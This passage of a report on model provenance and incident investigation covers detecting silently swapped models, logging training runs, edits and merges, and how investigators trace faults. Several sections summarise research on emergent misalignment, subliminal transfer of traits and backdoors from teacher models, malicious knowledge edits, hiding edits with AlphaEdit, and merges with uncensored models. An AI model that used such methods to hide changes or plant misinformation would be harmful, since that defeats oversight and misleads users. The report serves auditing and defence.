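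| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Log probabilities for one token | AUC 0.915; $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | The first token, at minimum temperature | AUC 0.9; $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Mei and colleagues, 2026 | 200 answers, and a local copy of the model | At most 6.9% false alarms on any of 26 honest services; power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 trials with 10% of answers replaced |

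The rates come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the tests directly. The 2024 test reached an AUC of only 0.670 on Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, which includes changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. When Mei and colleagues set the tests from Gao's and Zhu's teams to tolerate honest differences in settings, the tests detected none of the 10% replacements in short answers.

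Even the newer tests miss changes that matter here. Training an adapter changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of steps, and all the methods in the 2025 comparison struggled to detect it. *API-TAIL* almost never flagged 4-bit copies when the answers were short, so it might well have missed the pharmacy's switch from B to C. But when it was used to audit a service that openly adds its own system prompt, it flagged the service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

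The tests have nevertheless found many unexplained changes. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two said they could not share details. In the 2026 study, the researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One coincided with Together AI's redirect of Mistral-7B on 29 January. The researchers call the replacement an "entirely different" model, while Together AI says it is of the same lineage.

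That match suggests these tests are best used to check a provider's log. Nobody can run them on last month's model unless the operator still has it, but a regulator who collects the model's answers continuously can compare the dates of the alarms with the log. An alarm without a matching entry is a good reason to investigate, although the cause may have nothing to do with the weights.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

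In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this entirely to faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

On 5 August, the system began misrouting about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers intended for an upcoming version that could take much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Because the routing was "sticky", follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected much more than others.

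Two more faults came from changes in late August. A misconfiguration occasionally made the models insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Engineers also rewrote the code that selects each token and removed a workaround from December 2024 that they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Anthropic dates the rewrite to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another, and a deployment log should settle which date is correct.

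A log of weights alone would not have helped, because the same root hash could have appeared beside both good and bad answers throughout August, and an investigator might have concluded that nothing had changed. To find these faults, she would also have needed the server group, chip type, and versions of the serving software and routing rules for each response. She could then have compared complaint rates between server groups.

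Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find the causes. Their benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations they could read, and the symptoms varied between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. A shared timeline of complaints and deployments might have helped the engineers see the connection sooner, but only if it had included routine traffic changes.

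Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), has updates timed to the minute. For instance, Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the models affected by one of the faults at 18:30 UTC on 12 September. These times show when engineers understood the problem, but someone investigating a particular bad answer needs to know when the request went wrong.

### Keeping the checkpoints

A hash can confirm that a file is the right one, but nobody can recover the weights from it. An investigator can test the model that gave a harmful answer only if someone has kept its weights.

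A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB) per copy. A 4-bit version takes up about a quarter of that. A company that deployed a new 16-bit version every week would accumulate 104 TB in a year, or 208 TB with a backup. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the year's 52 checkpoints without a backup would cost about $25,000 a year, which is not a serious obstacle for a company that can afford to train such models.

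An operator that uses adapters can save storage by keeping one copy of the base model and adding only the much smaller adapter files. It can also discard a quantised copy if it keeps the parent, the exact program and the settings, and has confirmed that they reproduce the same root hash. Most intermediate training checkpoints are never served to customers, so they are less important to an incident investigation than those that were.

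Keeping a model available to users costs far more than storing it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* states that this cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served. The company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, without promising the same for other models. An investigator only needs temporary access, which an operator could provide by restarting an archived model for a few days of tests.

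In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models deployed for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to particular models, and the models' possible welfare. The document does not mention incident investigations or specify whether a "model" includes every modified checkpoint served under one name. The second omission is crucial for an investigator, because the archived version might not be the one that gave the answer. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi objects to the time limit and suggests that Anthropic arrange for others to take over the weights if the company ceases to exist.

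The weights alone may also not be enough to reproduce an incident. Loading Sonnet 4's archived weights onto today's repaired servers would probably not reproduce the stray Thai characters that appeared in August 2025. To do that, Anthropic would also need to have kept the faulty serving software and its settings, and to have access to the same type of chip.

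## Recording fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

With an archived copy of checkpoint A, the pharmacy's investigators could ask it about the children's painkiller again and see whether it still gives the wrong dose. To find out why, they would need a record of the training run that produced A, detailed enough to trace the mistake to the data, the settings or the base model. The engineers have nearly all of this information on the day of the run and can save it with little effort, but some of it may be impossible to recover a year later.

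### The record of one training run

The table shows what the record for A might contain. In this example the engineers trained the model on the 40,000 conversations twice, in batches of 64, so the run had 1,250 steps. Each step adjusted the weights once.

| Field | Entry for A | What an investigator can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Parent hash | Root hash of the public base model | Did the base model already give wrong doses? |
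| Data version | Hash of the 40,000 conversations after cleaning | Do any of them contain a wrong dose? |
| Data order | List of conversation numbers, in the order of training | What had the model just seen when the problem appeared? |
| Code commit | Identifier of the saved version of the training script | Did a bug cut off the ends of long answers? |
| Hyperparameters (training settings) | Learning rate, batch size 64, two passes | Did the engineers push the weights further than usual? |
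| Random seeds | 17 | Does the problem also appear with other seeds? |
| Hardware and software | Eight GPUs; driver and library versions | Did other runs on this setup go wrong? |
| Reward models or graders | None, because A had no reinforcement learning | Which answers earned high scores? |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Hashes for steps 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 | When did the problem first appear? |
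| Evaluations | Test report, with the hash of the tested checkpoint | Did anyone test children's doses? |
| Approval | Link to the chief pharmacist's decision of 5 March | Who accepted the risk, and what had they read? |
| Resulting hash | Root hash of A | Does this record describe the weights that were live? |

Checkpoints and the data order are much more useful together. For example, if the checkpoint from step 500 gives the right dose and the one from step 750 does not, investigators can use the data order to find the 16,000 conversations between those steps and read them first. Earlier conversations may also have contributed, so these are only a starting point.

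A seed may not be enough to recover the order of the training data, because in conventional training software the order also depends on how many processors share the work (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, *OPEN-1B*, 2026). If a run crashes at step 1,050 and restarts from a checkpoint saved at step 1,000, the log will contain steps 1,001 to 1,050 twice. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, treats the segments of an interrupted run as one lineage and resolves the overlap in a fixed order.

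Software can fill in many of the fields. Ojewale and colleagues' library saves the learning rate, batch size, number of passes and seed. It can also register a dataset's source, version and number of rows, but the hash is optional, and without it an edit to the file could go unnoticed if the version number stayed the same. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, describe a similar library, yProv4ML. It uses W3C PROV, a general standard for provenance, in which a run "used" its inputs and each output "wasGeneratedBy" the run. They also propose saving code differences and the commands that engineers type. This would help when an engineer changes a line and starts training without committing the change, because the commit in the record would point to the wrong code.

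Reinforcement learning needs a longer record because the model's answers and their scores don't exist until the run is under way, so a hash of the prompts doesn't cover them. The developer should also keep the answers, the scores and the exact grader, which may be a program, a set of instructions for another model, or a reward model trained to predict people's preferences. A reward model needs its own record because it has its own weights and training data. Ojewale and colleagues want the audit trail to connect the original human feedback to the preference datasets and reward models that came from it, and to the training runs that used them.

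### The manifests of SLAI T-Rex

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes a working system that links such records. The institute adapted two DeepSeek models to operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. The five stages were further pre-training on specialist texts, fine-tuning, conversion to a standard file format, deployment and evaluation.

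As soon as a stage finishes, the software writes a manifest with the actual file locations, the main settings and links to earlier stages. It saves one copy in the same folder as the stage's output, such as the converted weights, and sends another to a central registry. Anyone who receives the folder can then look up the model's history even if the registry is unavailable.

The team's results show why the links are useful. On one benchmark, fine-tuning alone raised the smaller model's score from 34.26% to 48.73%, while fine-tuning after the further pre-training raised it to 59.39%. To check the 59.39% figure, an outsider would need to know which pre-trained checkpoint the engineers started from.

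Each link also has a confidence label. The strongest label means that the later stage read the earlier stage's manifest directly. A weaker one means only that fine-tuning loaded its starting weights from a folder with the same name as the one where pre-training saved them. The label "missing" means there is too little information to establish a link. Engineers can register old runs afterwards, and the dashboard shows any gaps in their history. The labels would help an investigator distinguish guesses from facts.

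The weaker label calls for caution because the names would still match if someone had overwritten the files in the folder between the two stages. Comparing hashes would reveal the change, but the description of the manifests doesn't mention hashes or approvals. The link from a test result to a deployment is also optional. If an engineer leaves it out, the evaluation runs normally, but nobody can automatically trace the score to specific weights.

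### Why repeating a run gives different weights

Even a complete record would probably not let the pharmacy's engineers recreate A, mainly because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

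A GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines the results can vary, which can slightly change the total. These differences can grow during training because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Donaghy and colleagues list several other causes of differing results. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different makes of chip.

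Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to repeat exactly, because a rounding difference can change one word of an answer, and the model then trains on a different answer. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* used a seed of 0 for its main training runs but does not claim that they are repeatable bit for bit.

Repeated runs can still be similar on average. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs from one checkpoint had average benchmark scores within about two points of each other. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which varied only the seed when training adapters, found that variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated a small model's original training with the same starting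 weights and seed, and the new models behaved barely more like the original than models from separate runs on the same data did.

Reruns show what a training recipe tends to produce. If nine out of ten reruns gave the wrong dose, investigators would have good reason to suspect the data or the settings. If only one did, A's mistake might have been bad luck, and further reruns would not show what happened in the original run.

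Developers can make training repeatable if they plan for it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes low-level software that makes training reproducible, which its developers find useful for debugging. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab made a model's answers identical across 1,000 runs, though the first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and then helped extend the method to reinforcement learning. Donaghy and colleagues went further with OPEN-1B, a model of 1.6 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every sum and of all the training data, and published a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step of the original training on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit.

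The strictest proofs of training rely on this kind of replay. It requires a complete record, because a single wrong setting would change the result and a rerun cannot recover a data order or grader that nobody saved. For the great majority of runs, which are not repeatable, the record remains the main account of what happened.

### Keeping every adapter

If a developer can't recreate a checkpoint, the safest course is to keep it, which takes very little storage for adapters. The most common kind is the low-rank adapter. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains that this adapter restricts the change in each weight matrix (a rectangular grid of weights) to the product of two smaller matrices. The "rank" is the length of their short side.

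Take a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and an adapter of rank 16:

- The full matrix has 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers.
- The adapter has one matrix of 8,192 × 16 and one of 16 × 8,192, which together have 262,144 numbers.
- The adapter is therefore 1/256 of the size of the matrix, or about 0.4%.

A model with 500 such matrices, at two bytes per number, would take up about 67 GB, and the adapter about 262 MB. If the developer trained a new adapter every day for a year, all 365 would take up 96 GB, less than one and a half copies of the model. At the $20 per terabyte per month assumed earlier, storing them would cost about $2 a month.

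### Small runs with broad effects

Small training runs need full records as well as large ones, because training on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour in general. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

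In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result at OpenAI and found the same effect with wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They wrote 6,000 questions for each field. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its ideas included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

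In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on bad answers of a single type, such as medical advice, using about 4,100 prompts per dataset. Before training, 6.7% of the model's answers were coherent but misaligned, meaning unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful. After training, the average was 83% in tests that covered both advice and critiques in medicine and sport. Misalignment spread more easily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. A developer who trains a model to give medical advice should therefore also test its advice on other subjects, and the record should state what the tests covered.

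The grader can also cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in one field, and the model became more broadly misaligned. The questions in such a run can be ordinary, so an investigator who had only the prompts would have no reason to suspect anything.

Further training can also hide the problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. A developer could therefore introduce a serious fault and remove it between two releases, and tests of both releases would find nothing wrong. Anyone who used the model in the meantime could learn of the fault only from a record of the training runs between those releases.

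The evidence for such quick recoveries is disputed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also produced emergent misalignment, using 6,000 pairs of good and bad answers about finance. About 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment overall is less robust than earlier studies claimed. Their result is also a good reason to keep the dataset itself, since a description such as "safe financial advice" would not have revealed the difference in length.

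Most of these experiments used deliberately bad, machine-written answers. With natural data written by people, Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The pharmacy's 40,000 conversations would probably not have such a dramatic effect. Still, the number of examples is a poor guide to the risk, and a legal duty based on the amount of computing would not cover runs as small as these.

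### Teacher models in the lineage

In distillation, a student model can acquire a trait that nobody can find by reading its training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In the standard experiment, as Feng and colleagues explain it, researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, starting from the same base model and without the system prompt. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

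How often subliminal learning occurs depends heavily on the training method. With 25,800 examples, Feng and colleagues' student named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after training with a rank-1 adapter. An investigator would therefore need to know the adapter's rank to judge whether subliminal learning was likely.

Traits also transfer much more readily when teacher and student share a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared pairs of small models. When teacher and student had the same base model, 97% of the students developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in the control group. In those students, the median increase in the probability of naming it was 35 percentage points. When the base models had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different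 order, the figures fell to 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student, which come from different developers. An investigator should therefore look first at teachers with the same parent hash as the student, without ruling out the others.

The same process can transmit traits more important than a harmless preference for an animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills can transfer, as can backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. In one experiment, a student became much better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to general instructions. Askin and colleagues tested whether misalignment would pass from a teacher to a student. The table gives the student's average rate of misaligned answers, which was 6.7% before training. The teachers'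 average was 83.3%.

| What the teacher provided | After training on general prompts | After training on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Scores for each word of the student's own answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Written answers, with the probability of every possible next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |

For the general prompts, the researchers filtered the teachers' written answers to remove any visible misalignment. In the middle row the teacher wrote nothing, so a record listing only who wrote the training text would omit the teacher. The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment the student picked up, and the teacher determined which tasks and topics the misalignment affected most.

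The record should therefore include every teacher's hash, its system prompt, what it contributed, and the rules for filtering its output. The system prompt is essential because in the cat experiment the teacher's weights were ordinary and its preference came entirely from the prompt. If the teacher belongs to another company, the developer may not have its hash, but should at least save the model name, the dates and all the output.

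The record should also link to the teacher's own training record. Tang and colleagues used invented documents to train a preference into some of their teachers. When they moved the relevant sentences from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased but passed on much less of the bias, which a test of the teacher alone would not have predicted.

Developers can also use a teacher without realising it. If an older chatbot wrote some of the replies in the pharmacy's 40,000 conversations, that chatbot was one of A's teachers.

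### Models that update continuously

Cesarano and Monperrus describe a loop in which operators collect a deployed system's answers and its users' reactions, and use them for further training. Suppose the pharmacy automates this loop. Every hour, its software trains a new adapter on the latest conversations and customer ratings, and deploys it. To keep the log short, the engineers record only the version that is live on Sunday night.

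The assistant now has 168 versions a week, and the log contains one of them. On Wednesday afternoon, an update makes the assistant recommend double doses of a cough medicine. By Thursday morning, training on the pharmacists' corrections has removed the fault. A customer complains the following week. The investigators test both Sunday versions, find that both recommend the right dose, and may well conclude that the customer misread the answer.

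If the engineers stored all the week's training data as one batch, the investigators might find the conversations that caused the fault, but they couldn't tell which update used them or which customers received the faulty version. Less frequent updates can cause a similar problem if they combine several changes, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did in April 2025.

In this loop, each version's answers become training data for the next. All the versions share a base model, the condition under which subliminal learning is strongest. Each saved conversation should therefore include the hash of the version that wrote the answers, so an investigator can trace a trait back through the updates.

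Nobody can read and approve 168 versions a week. The chief pharmacist could instead approve the procedure, including limits on which data the software may use and a set of tests that every version must pass before it goes live. The log would then need to include the test results for each version, and the approval would need an expiry date.

Storage is manageable with adapters, since a year of hourly versions at 262 MB each would take up about 2.3 TB. If every update changed all the weights of the 67 GB model, a year's versions would take up nearly 590 TB, and storing them would cost almost $12,000 a month by the end of the year. An operator with repeatable training could save one full checkpoint a day and recreate the hourly versions in between from the data and settings, much as outsiders can replay the steps of OPEN-1B. Without repeatable training, the investigators can't recover a version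 that the operator has overwritten and can only read about it in the log.

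## Recording direct edits and merges

An engineer who edits or merges a model calculates new weights from existing ones, without the many training steps that make fine-tuning hard to repeat. Anyone with the parent weights and a complete recipe can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the checkpoint. With the same program and number format, the hashes should match. On a different system, the last digit of some weights may differ, and an investigator then has to compare the weights themselves and allow for rounding.

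### How ROME changes one fact

The classic editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". Meng and colleagues disrupted a model's internal signals and restored them one at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. The signals that mattered most were in certain middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Each of these layers takes a vector (a list of numbers) that identifies the subject, called the key, and multiplies it by a matrix W. The result is another vector, called the value, which contains what the model has learned about the subject.

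To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME changes W so that the same key produces a new value:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

- W is the original matrix and W' the edited one.
- k* is the key for the subject.
- v* is the new value, which leads the model to answer "Paris".
- C summarises the keys that the layer meets in ordinary text, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from common keys.
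- Λ is the gap between the new value and the current one, scaled so that the edit closes it exactly.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column multiplied by a row gives a whole matrix.

The added matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. A real matrix has millions of numbers, but the calculation is the same for one with four. Suppose W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns every key unchanged. Let k* = (1, 2) and v* = (3, 3), and let C have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 4).

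1. C⁻¹k* = (1/1, 2/4) = (1, 0.5).
2. Multiplying this by k* gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.
3. W currently turns k* into (1, 2), so the gap is (2, 1), and Λ = (2, 1)/2 = (1, 0.5).
4. The matrix to add has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25).
5. W' therefore has the rows (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.25).

The edited matrix turns (1, 2) into (3, 3), as intended. A subject with the key (1, −2) still produces (1, −2). But a subject with the key (1, 0) now produces (2, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), so the edit has also changed what the model retrieves about another subject. Testing is needed to find out whether users would notice.

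### What to store for an edit

The request alone ("move the Space Needle to Paris") is not enough to repeat an edit exactly. ROME calculates k* as an average over 50 random snippets of text that the model generates, and it also uses random snippets to search for v*, so a second attempt would give slightly different vectors. If the engineer stores Λ and C⁻¹k*, an investigator needs only the parent model to redo the edit. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, these two vectors have 20,480 numbers in total, or about 82 KB at four bytes each, while the full matrix has about 67 million numbers.

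Suppose a manufacturer raises its cough syrup's minimum age from 2 to 6, and a pharmacy engineer edits checkpoint B to match, producing checkpoint D.

| Field | Entry for D |
|---|---|
| Parent hash | 3f6c, the root hash of B |
| Location | Layer 17, second matrix of the feed-forward block |
| Vectors | Λ and C⁻¹k*, with the hash of the file that contains them |
| Requested fact | Syrup's minimum age: from 2 to 6 |
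| Program | Name, version, settings and number format |
| Tests | The new fact, paraphrases, other medicines, general ability |
| Reason and approval | The maker's notice; the chief pharmacist's decision |
| Resulting hash | Root hash of D |

The first three kinds of test follow Meng and colleagues, who checked each edited statement, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated statement. After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL got the edited statement right 99.8% of the time. ROME edits work in one direction only, so D may give the right age when a parent asks about the syrup but still recommend the syrup when a parent asks what is suitable for a three-year-old. The engineer should test both questions.

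Later methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit need longer records because they can change many facts at once and spread the changes over several layers. Each altered five matrices in the experiments reported in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). For a large batch, the simplest approach is to keep the edited matrices themselves.

The stored vectors can be sensitive. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that recovers the edited data from the weight update, which could expose personal information that the edit was meant to correct or remove. A regulator could use the same technique to check that an edit did only what the developer had declared. The log could hold a hash of the vectors, with the vectors stored under tighter access control.

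### Damage from repeated edits

A single edit rarely harms a model's general ability, but hundreds of edits can ruin it. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports applying 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. The model was stable at first but deteriorated rapidly after round 10, and by the end it had lost almost all of its edited facts and general language ability.

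Testing only the edited facts can miss severe damage to a model. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) reports that three of five combinations of model and method fell to roughly chance level on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after 1,000 edits. Two of the three used direct edits and the third used an adapter. MEMIT reduced Mistral to 24%, where guessing gives 25%, but left Qwen at 60.5%. Throughout these runs, the success rate for the edits stayed at 100%, and the usual check on neighbouring facts showed nothing unusual.

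Newer methods allow more edits before a model degrades. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) found that models edited with earlier methods fell to near zero on language tasks within about 4,000 edits, while its own method kept performance on most tasks stable through all 20,877. Since the number of edits a model can tolerate depends so much on the model and the method, each record should include a running count of edits and a new test of the model's general ability.

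General benchmarks will not reveal an isolated malicious edit. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes planting misinformation in Llama 3 with ROME. Scores on four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points, and one did not change.

### Finding and reversing an unlogged edit

If someone edits a model without logging the change, investigators can sometimes work out the new fact from the weights. Youssef and colleagues made 600 example edits and trained part of the model to name the new object (such as "Paris") when the edited matrix was in place, without asking the model about the subject. They then tested the method on edits that were not used in training.

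To reverse an edit, they split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one components, ordered by strength, and deleted the strongest, which a ROME edit tends to dominate. In GPT-2 XL, deleting one component restored the original answer in 87% of cases, while Llama 3 needed 15 deletions to reach 80%. The table gives the best results. "Traced" is the share of edits whose new object the method named correctly, and "reversed" is the share where the model's next token matched its original answer.

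| Editing method and model | Traced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| ROME, Llama 3 | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 91.2% | 62.9% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 91.2% | 54.9% |
| MEMIT, Mistral | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 2.8% | 64% |

The reversal figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best number of deletions by comparing the results with the original answers. An investigator without the original model would have to guess this number. The AlphaEdit results are more worrying because AlphaEdit makes the new object less prominent in the weights, so tracing almost always fails. Anyone who wants to hide an edit can choose that method.

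Other researchers start with a fact they suspect was edited. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes splitting the same question into unusual tokens, which can bypass an edit and bring back the old answer. Using only the edited model, this method detected whether a fact had been changed, with an average F1 score of 84.2% (F1 combines the share of edits found with the share of alarms that were correct). It would suit a check on the syrup's minimum age, but an investigator can't test a model on every fact it stores.

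Deleting the strongest components also removes edits that the developer wanted. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse chosen edits and keep the rest. For edits made to GPT-2 XL with ROME, deleting the strongest components preserved the model's answers on only 21% of the edits they wanted to keep, while their selective method preserved 74%. The pharmacy's engineer would need neither method for D, because she could subtract the logged matrix or restore B.

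### How a merge combines its parents

Most merging methods start from parents that developers fine-tuned from the same base model. The basic formula is

θ = θ₀ + Σλᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the weights of the base, θᵢ for those of parent i, and λᵢ for how much of that parent's change to include. The sum runs over all the parents. Suppose checkpoint A and the Spanish model share a base. For two of their weights, the pharmacy's 70/30 merge might look like this:

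| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| A | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Spanish model | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| A's change from the base | +0.2 | 0 |
| Spanish model's change from the base | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| B | 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.11 | 2.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.15 |

Because 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1, the base cancels out, and B is the weighted average of A and the Spanish model. If the engineer had included both changes in full (λ = 1 for each), the results would have been 1.1 and 2.5, and nobody could have repeated the calculation without the base. The record should therefore list the base as a separate input.

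Popular variants alter the changes before adding them, or combine the parents in another way, and each has settings of its own.

| Variant | What it does | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| TIES | Discards the smallest changes and, where parents disagree on direction, keeps only those on the winning side | Share of changes kept |
| DARE | Discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate | Share kept; random seed |
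| SLERP | Moves from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line | Position on the arc, often different for each layer |
| Passthrough | Stacks whole layers from different parents | Source of every layer, and of the parts before and after them |

The random seed is easy to overlook. If DARE keeps half the changes and doubles them, A's change of +0.2 to the first weight becomes either 0 or +0.4, depending on the seed. The merging tool *MergeSE* (2026) lets the user fix the seed, which makes the merge reproducible.

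In a passthrough merge, it may be unclear which model supplied the smaller components. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes merges that stacked layers from a base model and its chat version. The input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, came from whichever model supplied the first layers, and the final output layer came from the other model. The tokenizer came from the base model, as did the configuration, except for the maximum input length and the tokens that mark the end of an answer.

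Many engineers merge models with MergeKit, which reads the parent models, method and settings from a short text recipe. *LLMTailor* (2026) points out that MergeKit doesn't handle configuration files. An investigator who reruns a recipe could therefore reproduce every weight but get a different root hash because one line of the configuration differs, so she should compare the hashes of the weight files separately.

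Even a carefully published recipe can be incomplete. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) includes its full MergeKit files, which list the parents, proportions, method, number format and tokenizer source. The files specify a version of DARE that randomly discards 70% of one parent's changes, but they give no seed. They also omit the parents' hashes, and one parent appears only as "SFT-v1". An outsider could make a similar model from these files but could not confirm that it was the same one.

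### Inheriting unsafe behaviour from one parent

A merged model can inherit a parent's faults along with its skills. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges from three chat models, adding either a mathematics adapter or an "uncensored" model, modified to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They sent each merge 400 harmful requests. As the uncensored parent's share increased, the rate of harmful answers rose from 20% to 61% for Qwen and from 17% to 54% for Llama. The four merging methods differed by no more than 3.5 percentage points, so an investigator would learn much more from the parent's identity than from the merging method.

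The mathematics adapter seemed to make Qwen and Llama slightly safer, although Ma and colleagues attribute most of this to scoring errors. Mistral gave harmful answers to 48% of the requests before any merge and 51% to 65% afterwards, with little difference between the two additions. The effect of merging in one parent therefore depends on how robust the other already was.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied the broad misalignment that models can acquire from narrow training on bad advice. They merged an adapter trained on bad medical advice with either one trained on risky financial advice or a harmless one. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment survived each merge. For the merge with the financial adapter, 100% would mean that the merged model's misalignment equaled the weighted average of its two parents' misalignment.

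| Partner's share of the merge | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

Merging a harmful adapter with a harmless one reduces broad misalignment more than it reduces the narrow fault. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the Qwen merge, broad misalignment fell to 10% of its original level, but bad medical answers fell only to 37% of theirs. Such a merge could pass a general safety test and still give dangerous advice on medicines. If the record names the medical adapter as a parent, testers know to check the model's medical advice. These experiments merged only adapters, and the figures may differ for merges of whole models.

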